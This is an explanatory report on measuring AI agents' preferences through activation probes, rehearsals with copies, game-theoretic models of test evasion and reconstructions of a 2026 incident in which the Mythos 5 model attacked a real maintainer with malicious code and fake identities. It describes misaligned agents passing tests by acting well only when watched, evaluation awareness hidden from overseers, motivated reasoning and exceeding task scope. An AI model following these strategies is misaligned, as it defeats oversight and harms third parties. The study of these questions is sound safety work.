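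Reasoning can change the preference, so reading the logits without any reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their thinking first, the estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 in Gemma 2 9B. Reasoning also made the position effect larger in all four models and reversed its direction in one.

Finding the right logits is even harder for an agent that takes many actions. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was several tokens long, and many differently worded commands would have had the same effect. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities would give the probability of that exact command, but not the probability that the agent would delete the database in some way. The decisive step may also have come earlier, when the agent used the access key it had found.

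### Finding preferences in the activations

Before a model computes its logits, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A preference might show up in these numbers even when no single token expresses it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations of two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

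They began with ordinary choices. They offered each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included everyday requests, maths problems and requests for harmful help, and let it choose which to do. They then fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. Next they gave the model the tasks one at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the user's message. They used 4,000 of the tasks to train a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the activations:

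estimated utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

Here x₁, x₂, … are the activations. Training sets the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b so that the estimates match the fitted utilities as closely as possible.

On tasks outside its training data, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left an entire topic out of training, the overall correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

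If a model generally likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests, a probe could do well just by recognising a task's topic. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on the activations of a separate model that only encodes text, and it predicted the utilities less well than the original probe. They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. For example, when they told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's estimates for tasks about cheese shifted in line with the model's choices. Across the subjects they tried, the correlation between the two shifts was about 0.95.

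They then tested whether the pattern the probe had found could influence decisions. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. While Gemma was reading a pair of tasks, they added a small multiple of this direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

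This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, its choices stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Other parts of the activations may carry enough information for the model to decide without it. The intervention also had almost no effect on Qwen's choices, even though the probe was more accurate for Qwen.

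Another experiment suggests that Gemma has often chosen a task before it writes the first word of its answer. Gilg and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed about 57% of the choices. In a smaller follow-up, putting the replacement activations into prompts with two unrelated tasks still reversed about 31% of the choices. The activations at that point therefore seem to encode a position to pick as well as a preference for a task.

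### Applying a probe to a decision made once

Training a probe takes many choices, but these don't have to include the decision the observer wants to understand. A developer could train a probe on harmless tasks and then record a coding agent's activations while it works. If the agent had to choose between deleting a database and asking its user, the developer could use the probe to estimate the utility of each option from that single run. A large gap would suggest that the agent had a real preference, and a small one that it was merely picking. This method would follow Friedman and Duede's advice to ground internal measurements in behaviour.

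The estimates would still be imprecise. A correlation of 0.87 means that the probe's typical error is about half as large as the typical variation in utility between tasks. Comparing two options combines two errors, and if they are independent, the typical error in the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations. If the errors also follow a bell curve, an estimated gap of one standard deviation would point in the wrong direction about 8% of the time.

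A probe also can't correct for an agent's false beliefs. If a model mistakes a live database for a test copy, the probe may accurately measure its attitude to deleting a test copy, but not to deleting live data.

The probe's scores can change with the *persona*, or character, that the model has adopted. The probe gave harmless responses much higher scores than harmful ones when Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, but the order reversed when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play a cruel character. The scores partly reflected the new character's preferences, but their correlation with the utilities fitted to that character's choices was only 0.24. If an agent drifted into another persona during a long task, the scores could therefore become much less reliable, perhaps without the developer noticing.

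A probe can fail more badly when the model's weights change. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic and applied the original probe to it. The probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the new version's utilities, so it was useless. Probes transferred better between versions of a smaller Llama model that other researchers had trained to have different characters. After each round of training, a developer would have to check the probe against new choices and might need to train another.

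Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals. The developer of a closed model has this access, but an outside investigator who can only send prompts and receive answers does not. If nobody recorded the activations during the decision, recomputing them requires the original weights and the complete text.

Nobody knows how well a probe of this kind would work on an unfamiliar decision with high stakes. Leaving a topic out of the training data tests whether the probe can handle new subjects, but Gilg and colleagues used only requests that a model could read in a single message. None of them was a step in a long piece of work or would have destroyed anything. The probe's estimate for deleting a live database might be as accurate as its estimate for a maths problem, or it might mostly reflect how closely the deletion resembled the harmful requests in its training data. To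 find out, researchers would need another way to measure how much the model wanted to delete the database.

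## Running copies that cannot tell a test from the real decision

An operator can test a decision in advance by giving copies of an agent a staged version of it. For example, before giving a coding agent access to a live database, a company could start 200 copies of the agent, each with the same instructions and its own disposable duplicate of the database, and count how many delete it. If 30 of them do, the chance that the agent would delete the real one is probably between 11% and 21%. Repeating the choice across copies lets the company estimate this chance without risking real data, even though the real choice happens only once.

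Running copies works only if they follow the same policy as the agent that faces the real decision. A language model's probabilities depend on its weights and its input, so two copies that read exactly the same text will delete the database with the same probability, whatever their goals. But an operator preparing for a future decision doesn't know exactly what the agent will read, so the staged version will differ from the real one somewhere. The rehearsals will be misleading if the agent responds to that difference. Differences that reveal which version is real are the most troublesome.

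### What makes a copy the same chooser

To infer an AI system's preferences from a copy, an observer needs to know only whether the copy would choose with the same probabilities as the original in the same situation, and sharing the original's weights isn't enough to ensure that. The observer doesn't have to settle the philosophical debate over whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person.

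*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prompt matters. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they think someone is evaluating them. They then tested the trained model on a standard set of harmful requests, keeping its weights the same throughout. Without further instructions, it never added the sign. It added the sign to 5% of its answers when the researchers wrote in its system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) that it belonged to that family, and to 94.3% when they also wrote that this was an evaluation.

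An agent's history also matters, because a fresh copy with the original instructions will be a poor stand-in for an agent that has drifted into a different persona during a long task. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) mention one remedy in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, which is to let the agent run for a while, pause it and start many copies from that point, so that they all remember the same history.

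### Why an agent might disguise its preferences

Even a perfect copy may behave differently in a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues model this as a game between an operator and an agent. The agent is either *aligned*, meaning it wants what the operator wants, or *misaligned*. It takes N tests, and the operator then decides whether to deploy it. In each test, and again after deployment, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one, but only the choice after deployment has real effects. After deployment, a misaligned agent gets a utility of −1 from the good action and a positive utility R from the bad one. It gets 0 if the operator doesn't deploy it.

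Suppose the agent always knows whether it is being tested or has been deployed. An aligned agent acts well in both cases. A misaligned agent acts well in every test, because it loses nothing by doing so and passing gets it deployed, and then acts badly after deployment. Both types pass every test, so an operator who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned would still think so after a thousand tests.

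An agent doesn't have to plan this deception. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. It also describes researchers who were evolving digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

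### When the agent cannot tell which stage it is in

Now suppose the agent has *imperfect recall*, which here means that it can't tell whether it is in a test or how many tests it has already taken. Every decision looks the same to it, so it must act well with the same probability p each time. The operator deploys it only if it acts well in all N tests. If R is 4, a misaligned agent's expected utility is

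p^N × (4 × (1 − p) − 1 × p) = p^N × (4 − 5p).

An agent that always acts badly never gets deployed, so its utility is 0. One that always acts well gets deployed and then takes the action it dislikes, for a utility of −1. It can do better than either by mixing the two. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best probability of acting well, which for any R is

p = NR / ((N + 1)(R + 1)).

| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent acts well each time | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then acts badly |
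|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 22% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 77% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

An operator who started with even odds that the agent was aligned would raise them to 2.5 to 1 after it passed one test, and to about 24 to 1 after it passed ten.

Adding tests makes a misaligned agent behave better in each one, because any given decision is less likely to be the real one. The agent passes ten tests 4.1% of the time, but would pass them only 0.01% of the time if it kept acting well in just 40% of decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra opportunities to catch the agent always outweigh this improvement, so its chance of passing every test falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

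The calculation assumes that every copy cares about what the deployed copy achieves. A copy that cared only about the effects of its own action would have no reason to help another copy get deployed, so it would act badly every time and one test would catch it.

### What the rehearsals reveal about preferences

The share of good actions in these rehearsals does not directly measure what the agent wants. With ten tests, the misaligned agent acts well about 73% of the time, although it would act badly every time if it knew the decision was real. An observer could use the formula to infer that R is 4, but only if they knew what rule the agent believed it was facing. Ten rehearsals would also give only a rough estimate, since an agent with an R of 9 would act well 82% of the time.

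The results change if the agent gets +1 from acting well after deployment, so that it prefers this to staying undeployed but would still rather act badly. Its expected utility is now p^N × (4 − 3p), and it does best by always acting well if there are three or more tests. Because it can't recognise the real decision, it acts well there too. The operator gets good behaviour but can't distinguish this agent from an aligned one, and would discover the difference only if the agent later learned to tell real decisions from tests.

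Kovařík and colleagues work through the case in between, in which the agent gets 0 from acting well after deployment. They assume 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real tasks. The agent does best by acting badly about once in every 1,000 tasks. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it acts badly about ten times in the real tasks. More tests would hardly change the 37%, but the agent would act badly less often. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that an agent may find a harmful action that the evaluator can't distinguish from a good one, which no number of tests will reveal.

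### Whether the operator keeps to the rule

A misaligned agent's behaviour also depends on what it expects the operator to do after a bad result. Suppose a bad action does the operator 1 unit of harm and a good action brings G units of benefit. Chen and colleagues show that the operator has no reason to break the rule if R is at most 1/G and there are enough tests. If R is 4, the harm from a bad action must be at least four times the benefit of a good one, which is plausible if the bad action would be a disaster.

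If a good action is worth 1 and a bad one −1, an agent that acts well 73% of the time is worth about 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average, so the operator will be tempted to deploy it even after it has failed. But an agent that expects to be deployed even if it fails has less reason to act well. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues find, a misaligned agent acts well only half the time, and the operator gains nothing on average by deploying it.

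An operator could also let the agent remember everything and instead choose the number of tests at random. If the operator can commit to the result of the draw, this catches misaligned agents about as well. Without commitment, the tests are worthless, because the draw will sometimes require deployment when a misaligned agent is certain to act badly, and an operator who worries about this will back out.

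### Clues that a decision is real

An agent that sees imperfect clues about whether a decision is a test can act well more often when it looks like one. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still almost always catch a misaligned agent, provided that each possible clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test. This is because an agent that ever acts badly after seeing a clue will eventually do so in a test.

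A clue that appears only in real decisions is much more damaging. Suppose the agent has a chance q of seeing such a clue after deployment. It can act badly when it sees the clue and well the rest of the time, and will then pass every test. With an R of 4, its expected utility is

4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1,

which is positive if q is above 20%. If q is 25% and there are at least 15 tests, no other strategy is better for the agent, so adding more tests teaches the operator nothing. An operator therefore needs to know how often a real decision contains something that no rehearsal would, as well as how realistic the rehearsals are on average.

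### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

One way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. It asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the output was meant for a user or for evaluators, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

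These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one while working. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would recognise unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers had tested. The results also depend on the choice of transcripts. In one of the team's comparisons, all the models considered transcripts more realistic when a Claude model had written the replies.

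Developers often judge whether a model recognises a test by looking for remarks about testing in its written reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model makes such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of Claude Opus by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the newer version mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so counting remarks alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen. Such remarks haven't become rarer in every new model, since Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models.

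Researchers can also check a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models and found that each model's activations distinguished tests from real conversations to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned testing, at below 0.19 in every model.

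Such probes are hard to check because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test. For this reason, Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to add section signs. They then tried to predict the signs from the model's earlier activations, using probes and two other kinds of method, but none worked reliably. The best had a median score of 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would score 0.5, and it did little better than guessing on one set. An operator therefore has no dependable way yet to confirm that a copy believed a particular rehearsal was the real decision.

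### How much awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the copy does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that a model can represent the difference between tests and real use without acting on it. A model can also change its behaviour because of superficial formatting, without representing the difference in any general way.

The most informative experiments suppress a model's awareness of being tested and measure what changes. Anthropic did this in 2026 by adjusting the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model became more willing to help people misuse it, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Bharadwaj describes related work in which the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention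 testing more often, and that this makes them appear safer than they are.

A model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions testing. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add optional labels called type hints to Python code more often in tests than in deployment. When they steered the models towards reasoning that never mentioned testing, a gap of 7.0% remained in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because they had trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that models can adjust their behaviour without mentioning it, not that they commonly do.

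Earlier evidence also suggested that awareness of being tested can hide bad behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved more in runs where it had called the scenario real than in runs where it had called it staged. This comparison can't show that the model's belief caused the difference, because whatever made a run look real might also have affected the choice. Later that year, Anthropic addressed this problem by suppressing features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more, as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains.

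Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that comply more readily with harmful requests when they think there will be no real consequences. Donnelly and colleagues note that the direction of the effect in that study varied between models. An observer who learns that a copy recognised a rehearsal therefore can't assume that it would behave worse in the real decision.

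### How realistic a rehearsal can be

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of its own transcripts from various standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of its real conversations.

We can put these figures into Chen and colleagues' model. Suppose that about 95% of real decisions look real to a misaligned agent, but only 1.1% of tests do. With ten tests and an R of 4, the agent's best strategy is to act badly only when a decision looks real. It then passes all ten tests about 90% of the time, compared with 4% if it couldn't tell tests from real decisions. If no test looked real, it would always pass all ten.

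Williams and colleagues made more realistic tests by cutting off real conversations after one of the user's messages and having the model they were testing write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified at most about 14% of these tests as evaluations, which was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

They also used this method to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It did this 21 times as often as predicted.

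In these short exchanges, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. It mattered less that the new model was continuing conversations an older model had begun, and so didn't have exactly the history it would have had in real use. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Surroundings are much harder to reproduce when an agent uses files, networks and other services. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the rehearsal is meant to avoid. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. They gave this simulator the original code, records of past results and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared real continuations with simulated ones and mistook the simulated one for the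 real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. However, this was routine coding work at OpenAI, and the situations that are hardest to stage may also be the easiest to recognise as real.

The task itself can also make an agent suspicious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding sessions based on tasks their own staff had given a Claude agent. Models were close to chance at distinguishing these from the real sessions, and the best one picked out the simulation in 62% of pairs. But when the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, all the models judged these sessions more test-like than real ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise concludes that awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is, not how realistic the scenario is.

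Souly and colleagues think suspicion of a test may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks, because models probably don't do such work yet and could reasonably doubt that the task is real. They add that the rehearsal would still be representative if a real task of the same kind aroused the same suspicion. The rehearsals would then correctly predict the real decision, but both would show only what the agent does when it thinks nothing is at stake.

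Souly and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested sabotaged the research. They caution that a model might do so only when it was very confident it would not be caught, and a test may never make it that confident.

Rehearsals can also miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Even if every rehearsal were perfectly realistic, a million of them would have only about a 10% chance of showing the failure at least once.

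## Reconstructing a decision after it has been made

To rehearse a future decision, an operator has to guess what the agent will read before making it. After the decision, the operator may have a complete record of what the agent read and can start copies from the moment before it acted. Running the copies on the unchanged record shows how likely the action was, and editing the record can show what the action depended on. For example, an agent might have deleted a database. If its copies stop deleting it once a researcher adds a note that the data are live, the original agent probably didn't realize they were. If the copies still delete it, that explanation looks much weaker.

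### The incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve capture-the-flag hacking exercises, in which the agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

One of the agents ran on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When these failed, it tried to get harmful code into an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed because people noticed the code was malicious. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting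 as simulated characters in the exercise.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI found no resulting harm and wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

At least two explanations fit what Mythos 5 did. It may have been unwilling to harm people but believed nobody was there, or it may have cared little about harm compared with finishing the task. AISI could not responsibly repeat the choice on the live internet, but it still had the transcript and access to the model.

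### How AISI rebuilt the decision

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe how AISI reconstructed the decision. Their method uses *compaction*, a standard way of keeping a long task within the amount of text a model can read at once. When the history gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary, and the model carries on from there. The reconstruction had four steps:

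1. Take the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, and compact it. The resulting summary called real people "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones.
2. Add up to 16 edits indicating that the target was real or had no connection with the exercise. For example, one edit described an account as older than the exercise, and another warned of consequences for real people.
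3. Let a copy of the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the result of each command, using information from the original transcripts where possible.
4. Give the same summary to the model separately and ask it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16. They counted a copy as continuing if it harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

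The researchers questioned separate copies of the model, so the questions couldn't affect the copies that continued the task. Both groups had read the same summary, so different starting information couldn't explain a difference between what the model did and what it said.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to state more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

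The samples are small, so 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as about 86%, and 3 out of 25 with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But the difference between the two results is far too large to be chance.

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often continued in cases where, if asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour.

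### Separating a false belief from indifference to harm

Suppose an agent thinks that its target is real with probability q. Let H be the disutility of harming a real person, and let B be the expected benefit of continuing, which is the extra chance of getting the flag multiplied by the value of getting it. An agent that maximises expected utility will continue only if

B ≥ q × H, which means that H ≤ B / q.

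If Mythos 5 was certain that nobody was real, the attack puts no bound on H, so the edits were a way to raise q and tighten the bound. An agent that attacked only because it thought nobody was real should have stopped as evidence to the contrary accumulated. Mythos 5 didn't stop, which is evidence that the attack wasn't only an honest mistake.

The results still don't give a value for H, because that would require a point of indifference and Mythos 5 didn't switch at any number of edits. The explicit prohibition did stop most copies, but it changed more than their information about the target. One of the 16 edits had already described the maintainer as out of scope, so the copies may have stopped because they gave weight to a direct order, not because they had become more concerned about harm. Under the logit choice rule, a fall from at least 86% to 12% means the difference in utility moved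 by at least 3.8 units of noise. The experiment can't show how much of that came from obedience, from aversion to harm and from a change in belief.

The edits also affected B, because according to one of them the attack would not lead to the flag. An agent that believed the whole edited summary would have expected to harm a real person and gain nothing, so even a slight aversion to harm should have stopped it. The formula, taken literally, then implies that Mythos 5 was indifferent to harming people or wanted to harm them.

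More likely, the copies didn't act on everything they had read. The edited summary still contained a ranked list of next steps left over from the original plan, and most of them continued the attack. A copy could have followed the list without weighing the consequences. If so, the formula is a poor description of how Mythos 5 decided, and we shouldn't use it to estimate H.

### When the goal shapes the belief

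The formula also assumes that the agent works out q from the evidence before it considers its preferences. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which wanting to continue influences what the agent concludes about the facts.

They base this partly on the reasons Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 types of reason that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. In 34% of answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

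All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Some initial suspicion was reasonable, because hacking exercises often include staged people. But an agent reasoning impartially should sometimes make mistakes that favor the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

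The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits. The longer an attack had gone on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. They had Claude Opus 5 assess whether anything the copies had learned during the runs justified this answer. In 18 runs the new information pointed away from a connection between the maintainer and the exercise, in six it was neutral, and in only one it pointed towards a connection. So q may be much higher when an observer measures it at the start than when the agent takes a later step, and the agent's own progress may have lowered it.

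Suppose the evidence supports a q of 0.9, but the agent persuades itself that q is 0.05 because it wants to finish. An observer who uses 0.05 will conclude that H could be up to 20 times B, so the agent may be seriously concerned about harm, while one who uses 0.9 will conclude that H is at most 1.1 times B. The first observer accepts a belief that the agent's desire to finish helped produce, and the second attributes to the agent a belief it may not have had when it acted.

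The bad arguments might even be evidence that Mythos 5 cared somewhat about harm, since a completely indifferent agent would not need to convince itself that nobody would get hurt. But training could produce the same arguments without that concern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusions help them complete their tasks. They call their evidence for this fairly indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

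Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of motive. Someone who read only what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident could easily conclude that it had made an innocent mistake. Often the written reasoning doesn't mention harm. Among the reconstructed runs in which a model continued the attack, between 11% and 57% contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

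### Anthropic's reconstructions of similar incidents

Anthropic had already withdrawn a conclusion based on written reasoning. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and said the models appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they had said.

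In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the record in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise that the evidence was real, but mostly didn't while pursuing the task.

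Anthropic also edited the record just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of copies that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%. About 45% acted outside the exercise with or without the added signs, a result much like AISI's. But when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, no copy continued by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Mythos 5 apparently gave some weight to whether its targets were real, at least when the evidence was unambiguous.

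It isn't clear why one line worked when AISI's 16 edits had failed. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while AISI's edits were scattered through a long summary. AISI also restarted Mythos 5 later, when it had already begun to target the maintainer, and let it run longer.

Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that the effect of a reminder depends heavily on its position. A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the model had just read it, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This is hard to explain with a utility function over outcomes, because the options and their consequences were the same in both cases.

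In a second incident, an unreleased Anthropic model attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had seen the name, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The name did make a difference, since the model never backed down when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictitious one, but the original decision to stop was probably lucky. An observer with only the original record might have credited the model with a strong aversion to harming real companies. Over a longer run the model might have stopped more often, depending on how independent its successive decisions were.

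The options available to this model also affected its behaviour. It had begun looking for other systems after its assigned target shut down, and it had no way to abandon the task. When Anthropic offered it a way to quit without penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing the target. Its original decision to carry on therefore didn't show that it preferred attacking outsiders to giving up.

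Anthropic looked for further evidence in Mythos 5's activations, using a tool that describes them in ordinary language. At 19% of the steps where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence of hidden doubts, because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up.

### A resumed run is not the original decision

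AISI's copies didn't face exactly the decision that Mythos 5 had faced in July. They started from a new summary instead of the history the model had at the time. Even the version with none of the 16 edits differed from the original, because the researchers had removed the misleading words. The copies also received simulated responses. This probably had little effect on Mythos 5, which considered the possibility of a simulation in only 9% of these runs. But AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main reconstruction results because that model so often reasoned that it was in a simulation.

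The choice of starting point probably matters more. By the time AISI's copies took over, Mythos 5 had already set up an account and made a first attempt to get the maintainer to run harmful code. The reconstruction therefore measures its willingness to continue an attack rather than to begin one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 original runs, or about 21%, included unsanctioned actions. Perhaps Mythos 5 usually doesn't start such an attack but rarely abandons one it has started. The 21% isn't a clean estimate, however, because faulty instructions made the intended solution look forbidden in some of the original runs.

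### Eight models in new scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios like it and ran eight models several times on each. Every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a hacking exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

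| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
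| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's behaviour in July was therefore part of a broader tendency, but the percentages don't rank the models by how much they care about harm. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, yet GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, so it might act differently if attacking were easier. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process, and it might have gone further with a higher limit.

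GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it believed this, q was close to 0 and we can infer almost nothing about H from its attacks. The attacks do show that it was willing to exceed the limits of its task, since the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. A model with the same utilities as Mythos 5 could have scored as well as the newer models by recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, but when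 the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment.

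## Predicting a high-stakes decision from low-stakes choices

By the time investigators can reconstruct an agent's decision, the damage may be permanent. To predict the decision beforehand, an operator can measure what the agent does when little is at stake and extrapolate. For example, a company might watch how a coding agent treats scratch files, estimate the utility it assigns to keeping them, and use that estimate to predict what it would do with the customer database.

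The prediction assumes that the same utility function governs the small choices and the large one, and that the observer knows the function's shape at stakes beyond those tested. The first assumption fails if the agent has drifted into another persona by the time of the large decision. The second can fail even if the agent does not change.

### Functions that agree on every test

Suppose the company's tests cover losses of up to 100 files, and two formulas fit the agent's choices. In the first, losing n files has a utility of −n. In the second, further losses gradually matter less, and the utility is

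−10,000 × (1 − e^(−n/10,000)).

| Files lost | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −10 | −10.0 |
| 100 | −100 | −99.5 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |

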